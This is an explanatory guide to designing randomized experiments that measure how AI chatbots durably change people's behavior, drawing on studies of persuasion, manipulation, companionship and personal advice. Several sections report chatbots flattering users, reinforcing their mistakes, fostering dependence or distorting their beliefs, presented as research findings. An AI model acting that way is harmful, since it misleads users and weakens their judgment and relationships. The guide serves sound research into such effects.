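# How to design experiments that measure the lasting influence of AI on behavior

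## What lasting influence is and how an experiment can show it

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week, up from 200 million a year earlier. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write fluent replies from large collections of text. People ask them for medical and financial advice, argue about politics with them and sometimes turn to them for company. Tens of millions of people report using AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners.

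Researchers use human-subject experiments to study whether talking with an AI changes what people later do. They randomly assign some participants to encounter a certain AI behavior, then compare them with participants who did not. Developers already use such experiments when they release models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. These experiments are also useful for applying the European Union's AI Act, which forbids certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot's replies are weak evidence of such harm without some knowledge of how people respond to them.

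### Influence and its four outcomes

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that an AI system influences a person when it brings them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. The main difficulty in measuring influence is knowing what the person would have done, believed or felt without the AI. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about saving money and then saves some may have done so anyway.

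Influence, as defined here, can be intended or unintended. It includes persuasion, which Noels, Rogiers and colleagues limit to deliberate attempts to change someone in a specified direction in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental literature. It also includes manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues define as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and effects that nobody aimed at, such as when a user of a companion chatbot gradually stops calling friends. Influence can also be beneficial, as when a chatbot gets a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. Researchers studying harm have to state which change would count as adverse and why, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends.

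Suppose a company builds a chatbot that encourages people to save money. Researchers could measure its influence in four ways. They could ask participants to rate the importance of saving from 0 to 100, which measures an attitude, in a broad sense that includes stated beliefs and feelings. They could ask whether participants plan to save next month, which measures an intention. A month later, they could ask whether participants did save, which measures a self-reported action. Or, with permission, they could check participants' bank records, which measures an observed action, also called a behavioral outcome. One of these can change without another changing, so an effect on attitudes does not establish an effect on actions.

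Many studies measure something weaker than any of the four. Noels and colleagues treat ratings of how convincing a message is, how trustworthy its source seems and how well it is written as proxies, since a reader can admire an argument and keep the opposite opinion. Akbulut and colleagues went further than most by having participants restate their belief on a 0 to 100 scale after a conversation about public policy, finance or health. They then asked them for a commitment in principle in one task and for money in another.

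### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved in the same month without the savings chatbot, so its effect on that person can't be seen directly. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, an introduction from a research center that specializes in randomized evaluations of social programs, calls this unseen alternative the counterfactual. Every method of measuring an effect needs a substitute for the counterfactual.

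J-PAL's *Get Out the Vote*, a teaching case based on a real campaign, shows how poor comparisons give badly wrong estimates. In the week before the 2002 US congressional elections, volunteers phoned 60,000 people in Iowa and Michigan to urge them to vote, and reached 25,000. Of those reached, 64.5% voted, compared with 46.6% of the same people in 1998. This suggests a gain of 17.9 percentage points, but other things had also changed since 1998. Comparing the people reached with those who never came to the phone gave a gain of 10.8 points. Adjusting for age, household size, past voting and other known differences reduced the estimate to 4.6 points, and matching each person reached with a similar voter from the wider population reduced it to 2.8.

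But the campaign had drawn its 60,000 names at random from about two million potential voters, so the people it did not draw were a fair comparison group. Measured against that group, the effect of a completed call was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who pick up the phone were already more likely to vote, and their known characteristics did not fully account for that difference.

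Chatbot research has the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned participants to different ways of talking with a chatbot and different topics. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

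Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Suppose 2,000 volunteers join the savings study, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 to a treatment group, which talks with the chatbot, and 1,000 to a control group, which gets something else. Because assignment is random and the groups are large, they will be similar on average before the study begins in income, thrift and even traits that the researchers forgot to measure. A month later, bank records show that 400 people in the treatment group and 300 in the control group put money aside. The estimated treatment effect, meaning the difference in the outcome that the AI interaction caused, is 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies to the group as a whole. The experiment can't show which people saved because of the chatbot, since each person's counterfactual remains unobserved.

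Chance also leaves some imbalance between the groups, and a confidence interval expresses how much that matters. CUNY's *Inference for Two Proportions*, a statistics textbook chapter, gives the calculation. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically stray by luck, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. Going about two standard errors either way from 10 gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 14.2 points. With only 100 people in each group, the same 40% and 30% would give an interval from roughly −3 to 23, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

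The "95%" means that if researchers ran many valid studies and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). Reading it as a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 5.8 and 14.2 is a common mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that many readers overstate how certain an interval is. They still make fewer errors with intervals than when they are told only that a result is "significant" or "not significant". The calculation also assumes that the study ran properly. If the keenest savers in one group dropped out, or if participants saved to please the researchers, the interval would be just as narrow but centered on the wrong value.

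This result is in percentage points, so to compare it with a study that measured attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale, researchers use a standardized effect, written *d*. It is the difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. In the savings study, the outcome is yes or no and its spread is about 0.47, so *d* is 0.10 / 0.47, or about 0.21. An attitude study that found a rise of 5 scale points, with a spread of 24, would also have a *d* of about 0.21. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends standardized effects for combining studies and planning new ones. They are useful when studies measure different outcomes, as in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, intentions, compliance and ratings of the message.

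A standardized effect size no longer refers to anything a person did. Conventional labels, such as "small" for 0.2, do not restore that information. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* points out that Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed the labels, meant them as a last resort for planning studies. If the 10-point effect held among ten million users of the savings chatbot, a million more of them would save, whatever the label. A good report gives the effect in percentage points first, then the standardized figure.

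### Three meanings of "lasting"

The savings study measured people once, after a month. Whether its result counts as lasting depends on which of three claims we mean, and each claim needs a different experiment.

The effects of one conversation may last for weeks. To test this, researchers hold a single session and measure participants again later, without intervening in between. Costello and colleagues did this with people who believed in conspiracy theories, following up about 10 days and two months after a single dialogue with GPT-4. Noels and colleagues cite the study as one of the few follow-ups of its kind.

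An effect may also build up as people keep using the AI. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe "longitudinal effects", which appear or grow stronger only as the interaction continues. A single-session experiment can miss such an effect or get its direction wrong. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a project led by Hannah Kirk, used longitudinal randomized trials in which the researchers varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. Gausen, whose team ran the work, described a month-long trial with 3,500 people who came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. A survey given only after the first chat would have recorded their initial enjoyment but missed both changes.

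Finally, an effect may remain after the AI is taken away. *Persistence* (Frey and Rogers, 2014) observes that some behavior changes last after the program that produced them ends, while others stop as soon as it does. It proposes four ways a change can last: a habit forms, people come to think differently, continuing the behavior comes to take less effort or money than stopping, or something outside the program keeps rewarding it. A user of the savings chatbot who sets up an automatic monthly transfer is an example of the third, because stopping now takes more effort than continuing. Another user may look the same during the trial but save only when the chatbot sends a reminder, and will probably stop when the reminders do.

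Waiting a long time before measuring behavior is a poor substitute for taking the AI away. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with people who had spent five weeks in an experiment on social and emotional AI use, surveying them once about a year after the experiment ended. The survey had to include questions about how often they used each AI platform, because the experiment no longer controlled their use. Such a study can show how people are faring, but it cannot isolate what remains of the AI's effect once the AI is gone.

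### Why tests without people fall short

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and developers more often test the model alone. Gausen listed five kinds of evaluation in order of increasing cost and complexity: benchmarks that check whether a model refuses to influence people, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers, monitoring of chat logs, and randomized trials with human participants. Only the randomized trials compare people who were exposed to the AI behavior with similar people who were not.

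A benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, measures what a model writes, which does not always predict how the writing affects readers. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative cues and measured how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

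*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that language models identified medical conditions far more often alone than people did with their help. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. Some of the loss came from users leaving out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information. Users also left correct conditions that the model had mentioned out of their final answers. The models date from 2024, and today's would surely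 do better alone, but Bean and colleagues left open whether their users would too.

Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person. They restore some of the back-and-forth of a conversation, but using them assumes that a model reacts as a person would, which is the point in question. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), simulated users changed their stated views on the climate far more readily than real participants did.

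Chat logs cover many real users, but they seldom record what a user values or does next. For this reason, when Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, they mostly reported the *potential* for the chatbot to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They regard their estimates of actual distortion as a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Even with better records of later behavior, logs would still lack a control group. The share of worrying conversations in user feedback data rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in the kind of user who sends feedback. Logs are good for showing a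 designer where to look, since potential distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

### How rarely researchers have looked

Noels and colleagues surveyed experiments on AI persuasion made public between January 2022 and October 2025 and found that nearly all measured people only immediately after exposure. Besides Costello's study, they name three studies of political attitudes or candidate preferences that followed up after a month or more, and two trials of health and smartphone habits that ran for three and five weeks. The survey covered only the search results ranked most relevant, so it may have missed some follow-ups, but probably too few to change the overall finding. Trials of repeated use have since become more common, mainly in research on companionship and emotional reliance. The *International AI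 Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that some studies have found durable influence and calls for more research under realistic conditions.

A team that wants to fill the gap has to make several choices, which the savings chatbot can illustrate. The control group could get nothing, a leaflet or a chatbot with different instructions, depending on which question the team wants to answer. Participants might judge an invented person's finances, discuss a real decision from their past, or make a decision about their own money during the experiment. The outcome could be any of the four above. The team also needs a way to tell real saving from saving done to please the researchers, and a plan for finding people again weeks later, including those who have lost interest. It has to choose between one conversation and a month of them, and between paid volunteers and customers who use the product for their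 own reasons. Before collecting data, it should decide how many people to recruit and how to analyze the results. Together, these decisions determine whether a company could reasonably rely on the findings to release a model, or a legislature to write a rule.

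## Choosing what the AI is compared with

A treatment effect depends on what the control group gets as much as on the AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got two different answers about the same chatbot, depending on what they compared it with. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and side with what they already think. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then, depending on the decision, talked with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot before making their final choice. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways.

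The sycophantic chatbot widened the gap between people by a standardized effect of about 0.18 compared with the ordinary chatbot, but had no detectable effect compared with no chat. The ordinary chatbot had narrowed the gap by 0.22, probably by bringing up considerations that people had missed, and the added sycophancy undid most of this. An experiment with only the two chatbots would have correctly shown that sycophancy drives people apart, but not that people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot ended up about as far apart as people who decided alone.

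### What each control group isolates

For the savings chatbot, a team could choose among six kinds of control group.

| The control group gets | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| No contact | Does the chatbot change saving at all, for whatever reason? |
| A leaflet about saving | Does the chatbot do more than written advice? |
| A chat with the AI about hobbies | Does it matter that the chat is about money? |
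| The same chatbot with one trait changed | Does that trait, such as flattery, affect saving? |
| The previous model | Will replacing the old model change how people save? |
| A human adviser | Do people save more after talking to the AI than to a person? |

Comparing chatbot users with a no-contact group measures the chatbot's whole effect, including any effect of spending twenty minutes thinking about money. Some people in the no-contact group will use ChatGPT on their own, so researchers need to ask how often they did. If giving this group nothing seems unfair, researchers often use a waiting list. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, one group chatted with GPT-4, another chatted with a "supportive listener", and a third waited for its turn. The comparison ends once the waiting group gets its chat, so a waiting list is impractical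 for a follow-up of many months.

Researchers can also give the control group another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked with the companion chatbot Replika while the other played online word games. This controls for the effect of a daily task on a screen, though word games may have effects of their own.

A neutral chat is a stricter comparison because both groups talk with an AI. But assigning the topic can make the treatment unlike ordinary use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which some participants discussed assigned personal topics with ChatGPT and others talked about whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43.1% of the conversations on assigned personal topics and 9.6% of the open-ended ones. The effect of the assigned chats is therefore a poor guide to the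 effect of chats in which people choose their own topics.

A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another can compare the two directly. In their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann randomly used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, with the same instructions. This kind of comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the models, including their knowledge, tone and length of reply. That suits a decision about replacing the model, but it doesn't show which of those changes caused any difference in the results.

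Human advisers are harder to standardize, because a trained debt counselor, a friend and a stranger on a forum would each give a different result. Researchers also have to decide whether participants will know who is advising them. If they know, the results will partly reflect how they feel about taking advice from a machine. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) evaluates AI and human replies to people who seek advice online. Comparing replies is cheaper than assigning people to advisers, but a reader's preference for one reply doesn't show which advice they would act on.

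### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute that used a neutral chat as the control. The 2,302 UK adults in the trial each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while the control group, about one participant in nine, discussed a hobby or interest with the same model. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

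Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The difference is about 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. Without the hobby group, the chatbot's influence would have seemed much larger. Luettgau and colleagues also describe the difference as a 27% increase, since 75.6 is 27% more than 59.5, but reading that as 27 percentage points would greatly overestimate the effect.

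Even the 16 points need careful interpretation, because the chatbot gave advice in the hobby chats too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, although nobody had instructed it to. The trial therefore compared people who got more advice with people who got less, on different subjects. The two groups also reported on different actions. Trying a new board game is easier than asking for a raise, and people may have been planning to do either one anyway.

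Adding a no-contact group would not have solved this, because people who got no advice can't say whether they followed it. The outcome has to make sense in every group. To find out how much the advice changed behavior, the researchers would have had to ask everyone about the same action, such as whether they had seen a doctor since the first session. (Self-reports have further weaknesses, which a better control group does not remove.)

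For participants who discussed a personal problem, the researchers also varied three things about the chatbot. Its instructions either stressed safety or gave it minimal attention, and asked for either concrete or general advice. The chatbot either had or lacked the participant's personal details, including questionnaire answers. The researchers tested every combination of these options, which is called a factorial design, so there were eight groups (2 × 2 × 2) of about 255 people each.

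To estimate the effect of personalization, researchers compare the four groups whose chatbot had the personal details with the four whose chatbot did not. This comparison uses all of the roughly 2,000 people, as do the comparisons for safety and concreteness. Three separate trials with the same precision would need about 6,000 people. The design also shows whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

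Personalization raised reported advice-following by about 4 points, from 73.6% to 77.7%, with an interval from just above zero to 8 points. Neither of the other factors had a clear effect. The personalization result is easier to interpret than the 16-point difference because people in both groups discussed the same kinds of problem and got about the same amount of advice.

Between the first session and the follow-up, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety. Without a control group, this could have looked like harm from AI advice, but the rate was much the same among the control participants, who had chatted about hobbies.

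On a combined well-being score, the advice groups were 0.09 below the hobby group right after the conversation. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Participants with a personalized chatbot scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those without one, but no higher than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues describe the early difference both as a temporary reduction from personal advice and as a temporary boost from talking about hobbies. The study can't show which it was, because it had no group that skipped the chat. For the same reason, the finding that advice "does not improve" well-being means only that advice did no more for people than talking about hobbies.

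### A chatbot against official health information

Health agencies already publish information about vaccines, so an agency considering a chatbot needs to know whether it would work better than that material. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, using the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to four groups. All had children who were eligible for the vaccine but had not, or possibly had not, received it. One group got no message, and another read official health material. The other two talked with versions of GPT-4o instructed to encourage vaccination, one in its default style and one in a shorter, conversational style. Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their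 child within a year.

| Compared with no message | Immediate effect on intention (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The chatbots did better than no message but no better than the official material. After 45 days, the official material still had a modest effect on intentions, but neither chatbot did. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

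*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, analyzed 930 of the parents and gives more detail on how the researchers made the comparison even. Parents had to spend at least three minutes with either the official text or the chatbot. The text was 589 to 680 words long, and the chatbots wrote 623 words on average. If anything, the default chatbot had an advantage, since parents spent 70 seconds longer with it and it had access to their main reason for hesitating.

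Chatbots have done better in other trials with weaker controls. Sehgal and colleagues cite one by Xu and colleagues in which parents had to spend only one minute with an official brochure but spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. The chatbot group scored about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale of intention. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in China that compared two weeks of chatbot access with no intervention. Parents with access were almost four times as likely to have their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment, but a good leaflet might have achieved some of that increase.

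Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the three-country trial's senior author, argues in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot with nothing isn't a fair test. He is right for an agency choosing between a chatbot and a web page. But his colleague Neil Sehgal points out that hesitant parents might not spend three minutes on an official web page if nobody made them. Requiring a set time on each shows which works better once people pay attention. To learn which would work better in practice, researchers would have to let parents use or ignore each one as they pleased.

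### How a strong control can hide harm

A strong control is useful when the AI is supposed to help, because it shows whether the AI does more than a leaflet could. The default HPV chatbot raised intentions by about half a standard deviation, but its effect measured against the official material would be close to zero. When researchers are looking for harm, a strong control can mislead them. If a chatbot talked parents out of vaccination and the control group read an equally effective anti-vaccine leaflet, the treatment effect would also be close to zero, even though both groups had been harmed.

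Comparing a new model only with the previous one can also hide most of its effect. Suppose that 5% of people take out a high-interest loan without any AI, 11% after talking with the old model and 12% after talking with the new one. The new model seems almost harmless if its effect is measured against the old model (1 point), but its effect compared with no AI is 7 points. A developer who only compares each model with the one before could approve a long series of small increases.

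An experiment that compares an AI with static material also needs a third group that receives neither, or at least receives material that nobody would expect to persuade. Static material can also influence people. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group flash cards, and an effect measured against those cards leaves out any influence the cards had. With three groups, researchers can report how much the AI changes behavior and how much of that change is specific to the AI.

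### Changing one trait and checking the change

To find out why a chatbot has an effect, researchers keep the model the same and change one trait. The simplest way is to change the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. Conlon and Schwardmann used two system prompts that were identical except for a line telling the more sycophantic chatbot to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The choice of comparison chatbot also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes both a neutral and a challenging chatbot, because sycophantic and challenging chatbots could have different effects even if sycophancy itself had none.

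A different prompt does not guarantee different behavior, so a manipulation check tests whether the trait actually differed between groups. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model list the arguments in each conversation and compared a sample of its ratings with people's. The ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 58.7 points. Because users influence what a chatbot writes, the researchers also checked each chatbot's first replies to 60 standard opening messages, where the gaps were 23.4 and 66.2 points, respectively.

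Researchers can also ask participants what they noticed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a tested questionnaire, on which people rated highly sycophantic chatbots far above less sycophantic ones (*d* = 2.32). The questionnaire measures whether people perceived the chatbot's behavior, while a text check measures the behavior itself. A trait may affect people who do not notice it, so a weak questionnaire result alone is not enough reason to discard a study.

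A finding of no effect is hard to interpret unless a check shows that the two versions of the AI clearly behaved differently. In the personal advice trial, the instruction to give concrete advice made the chatbot give advice only slightly more often. Concrete advice may be no easier to follow than general advice, or the two versions may have been too similar to reveal a difference.

Participants can also undo a manipulation, for example by telling a cold chatbot to act like a close friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a way to prevent this. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added or subtracted it at different strengths while the model wrote. In simulated conversations where users asked for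 a change of style, models whose style was set by a prompt shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

The researchers also checked for unwanted changes. Before the main trials, 297 people rated conversations for warmth and coherence, and the researchers ran the steered model on 12 standard benchmarks. Coherence and most abilities held up well at the steering strengths used in the trials, but sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested to 88.6% at the warmest. Some of the effects attributed to friendliness could therefore come from sycophancy. Researchers who find such a side effect can try to remove it or describe the treatment as a combination of the two traits.

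### Default behavior and prompted behavior

Experimenters often instruct a model to behave badly because a strong version of a trait is easier to study. The result shows how the model could affect people if an operator gave it such instructions or if training went wrong, but not how the released product affects them. To measure that, researchers need to test the model's default behavior, using the settings customers get.

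*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested both. It asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess, a chatbot showed them another set that fit the rule. The rule was found by 8.4% of people when the chatbot was told to pick sets that also fit their guess, 5.9% with GPT-5.1's default behavior, and 29.5% when the sets came from a random list. In this task, the ordinary chatbot hindered people about as much as one designed to confirm their mistakes.

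Prompted behavior can also differ from default behavior. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. The version they had prompted was much more sycophantic than existing models, so its results describe a product that companies could build but had not. Prompted behavior can stand in for default behavior if the researchers show that the two match. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) checked that its sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. But it compared that chatbot with a non-sycophantic AI, so, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, it doesn't show how people would have judged their conflicts without AI.

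### Writing down the comparison

A team can avoid most of these problems by writing out the comparison before it builds anything.

1. Name the decision that the result will inform, and what people would have or do if the AI were not there. This is usually the best control group.
2. Describe what each group gets in the same terms: the model and its version, the full instructions, the topic, the time, and what the AI knows about the participant.
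3. Mark every difference between the descriptions. Remove those that have nothing to do with the question, and treat the rest as part of the treatment.
4. Check that people in every group can answer the outcome question, and that it refers to the same action for all of them.
5. Decide how to check that the intended difference occurred, and how large it has to be.
6. Write the conclusion that a result near zero would support. If that conclusion is of no use to whoever has to decide, add or change a control group.

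For the savings chatbot, the question might be: "Among UK adults with less than £500 in savings, how much does the share who put money aside within a month differ between people offered the chatbot as customers will get it and people offered our current two-page leaflet, if both groups can spend as long as they like?" If about 30% save in each group and the interval around the difference is narrow, the company can conclude that offering the chatbot instead of the leaflet makes little difference to saving. To claim that the chatbot itself has little influence on saving, the company would also need a group that got neither.

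## Hypothetical, recalled and live situations

Suppose a team wants to know whether a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel. The team could give everyone a vignette, a short invented situation such as having left a brother out of a party, and ask them to answer as if it had happened to them. It could use a recalled scenario, in which participants describe a real quarrel from their past and discuss it with the chatbot. Or it could recruit people who are in the middle of a quarrel and find out a few weeks later whether they made up.

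| Situation | What researchers control | What they lose | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | The facts, and if they wish every word of the AI's reply | Personal stakes and any real action afterwards | A few minutes per person, and almost anyone can take part |
| Recalled scenario | The kind of event, but not its details | The other person's side and, if the matter is settled, any later action | Screening, a longer session and some risk to privacy |
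| Live problem | Which AI each person talks to, and little else | Uniform problems and a quick result | Weeks of follow-up, more participants and a duty to avoid real harm |

### One AI behavior tested in two formats

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues used the first two formats to study sycophancy. For the vignettes, they took four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, forum users had decided the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o's response had supported the writer. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage.

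Each of 804 participants imagined having written one post and read a single AI reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. They then rated how right they had been on a 7-point scale. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the conflict.

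In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds before answering the same questions. The researchers had instructed the model to regard the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

Cheng and colleagues published the journal version in *Science* in March 2026. It reports the same results for both experiments and adds a second vignette experiment, in which the researchers told participants that the reply came from either a person or an AI.

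| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Vignettes, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Recalled conflicts | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These figures are differences between people whom the AI supported and people whom it criticized. The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of each effect may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so.

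The vignettes made it easy to vary one feature of a reply and keep the rest the same. Neither a warm, chatty style nor the reply's supposed author had a clear effect on either outcome. But participants had to imagine a lot. In one vignette, participants, whose average age was 38, had to answer as a 15-year-old girl who had told her mother that her aunt was the one who raised her.

### Why the effect was smaller for recalled conflicts

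The smaller effect in recalled conflicts is weak evidence that people are harder to sway about their own lives, or that vignettes exaggerate the effect of sycophancy by a factor of two or three. The two vignette experiments used the same four conflicts, yet their results differ by about half a point on feeling right. The effect in recalled conflicts is only about half a point smaller than in the second vignette experiment on each outcome.

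Even that drop has several possible causes. The vignette group read one reply that opened with a verdict, while the other group had a conversation in which they could argue, add facts or change the subject. The model in the conversations also had instructions not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it, which could have weakened its effect on apologies in particular.

The conflicts also differed. The forum had clearly blamed the writer in every vignette, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a point. This probably affected people's starting points. The percentage changes in the journal version imply that criticized participants rated themselves at about 3.3 out of 7 in the first vignette experiment and about 4.2 in the recall experiment, so flattery had less room to raise ratings there.

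A two-by-two experiment could separate these causes. Everyone would first write down a conflict they remember, so that the groups contain the same kinds of people. Half of them, chosen at random, would then discuss their own conflict, while the other half would imagine themselves in a conflict that another participant had written down, used with that person's permission and without names. Within each half, some people would get one reply and others eight rounds of chat. Each of the four combinations would have a sycophantic and a critical version, making eight groups. The model's instructions for each version would be the same across all four combinations.

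Suppose sycophancy had these effects on how right people felt:

| | One reply | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's conflict | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Own conflict | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Discussing one's own conflict lowers the effect by 0.6 in either column, and having a conversation lowers it by 0.4 in either row. Cheng and colleagues' experiments correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 1.0 because both factors differ between them. The choice of conflicts can't explain any of the differences in this design, since the same kinds of conflict appear in both rows.

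If answers varied as much as they did in the recall experiment, 1,600 participants would be enough to estimate the effect of discussing one's own conflict to within about 0.3 points. Testing whether conversation matters more for people's own conflicts than for other people's would take a larger study, because with 1,600 participants the estimated difference would be uncertain by about 0.6 points.

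### How to ask people for a real event

Cheng and colleagues used cued recall, which gives people an example to jog their memory. If people were only asked to "think of a conflict", they would recall anything from a dirty kitchen to a divorce, and some would think of nothing. The preprint of the study describes the procedure most fully.

1. Participants read four short examples, such as one about a partner who was hurt by a secret visit to an ex's art show. The others involved meddling in someone's business, leaving someone out and making someone uncomfortable.
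2. For each example, they said how familiar they were with that kind of situation. Only people who had experienced something "very similar" to at least one example could continue.
3. The computer picked one of the matching examples, keeping the four kinds about equally common, and participants described their own version and their side of it.
4. They explained the situation to the chatbot, which opened with a standard greeting, and took the conversation wherever they liked for eight rounds.
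5. After the ratings, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion and that it was not a real judgment of them.

Screening added to the cost because the researchers recruited 1,713 people and also paid the 881 they screened out. Those who stayed received $4 for 20 minutes, compared with $2.50 for 12 minutes in the vignette experiment. The results apply to people who can remember such a conflict and are willing to describe it, who are probably the same people who would bring one to a chatbot.

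People remember selectively, and asking for their side of the story encourages this. Participants wrote their accounts before the chat, so this should affect both groups equally and leave the comparison between them fair. The chatbot still responds to a version of events in which the user already looks fairly good. That is realistic, because ordinary users also give only their own side, but it means researchers cannot tell whether the advice suited the actual conflict.

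Cheng and colleagues also chose mild conflicts, both to avoid distress and sensitive disclosures and to have cases in which people might change their minds. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a user who is deciding whether to leave a marriage or cut off a parent. Someone with a firm opinion about a serious conflict might be harder to influence, or might have more to lose if swayed even slightly.

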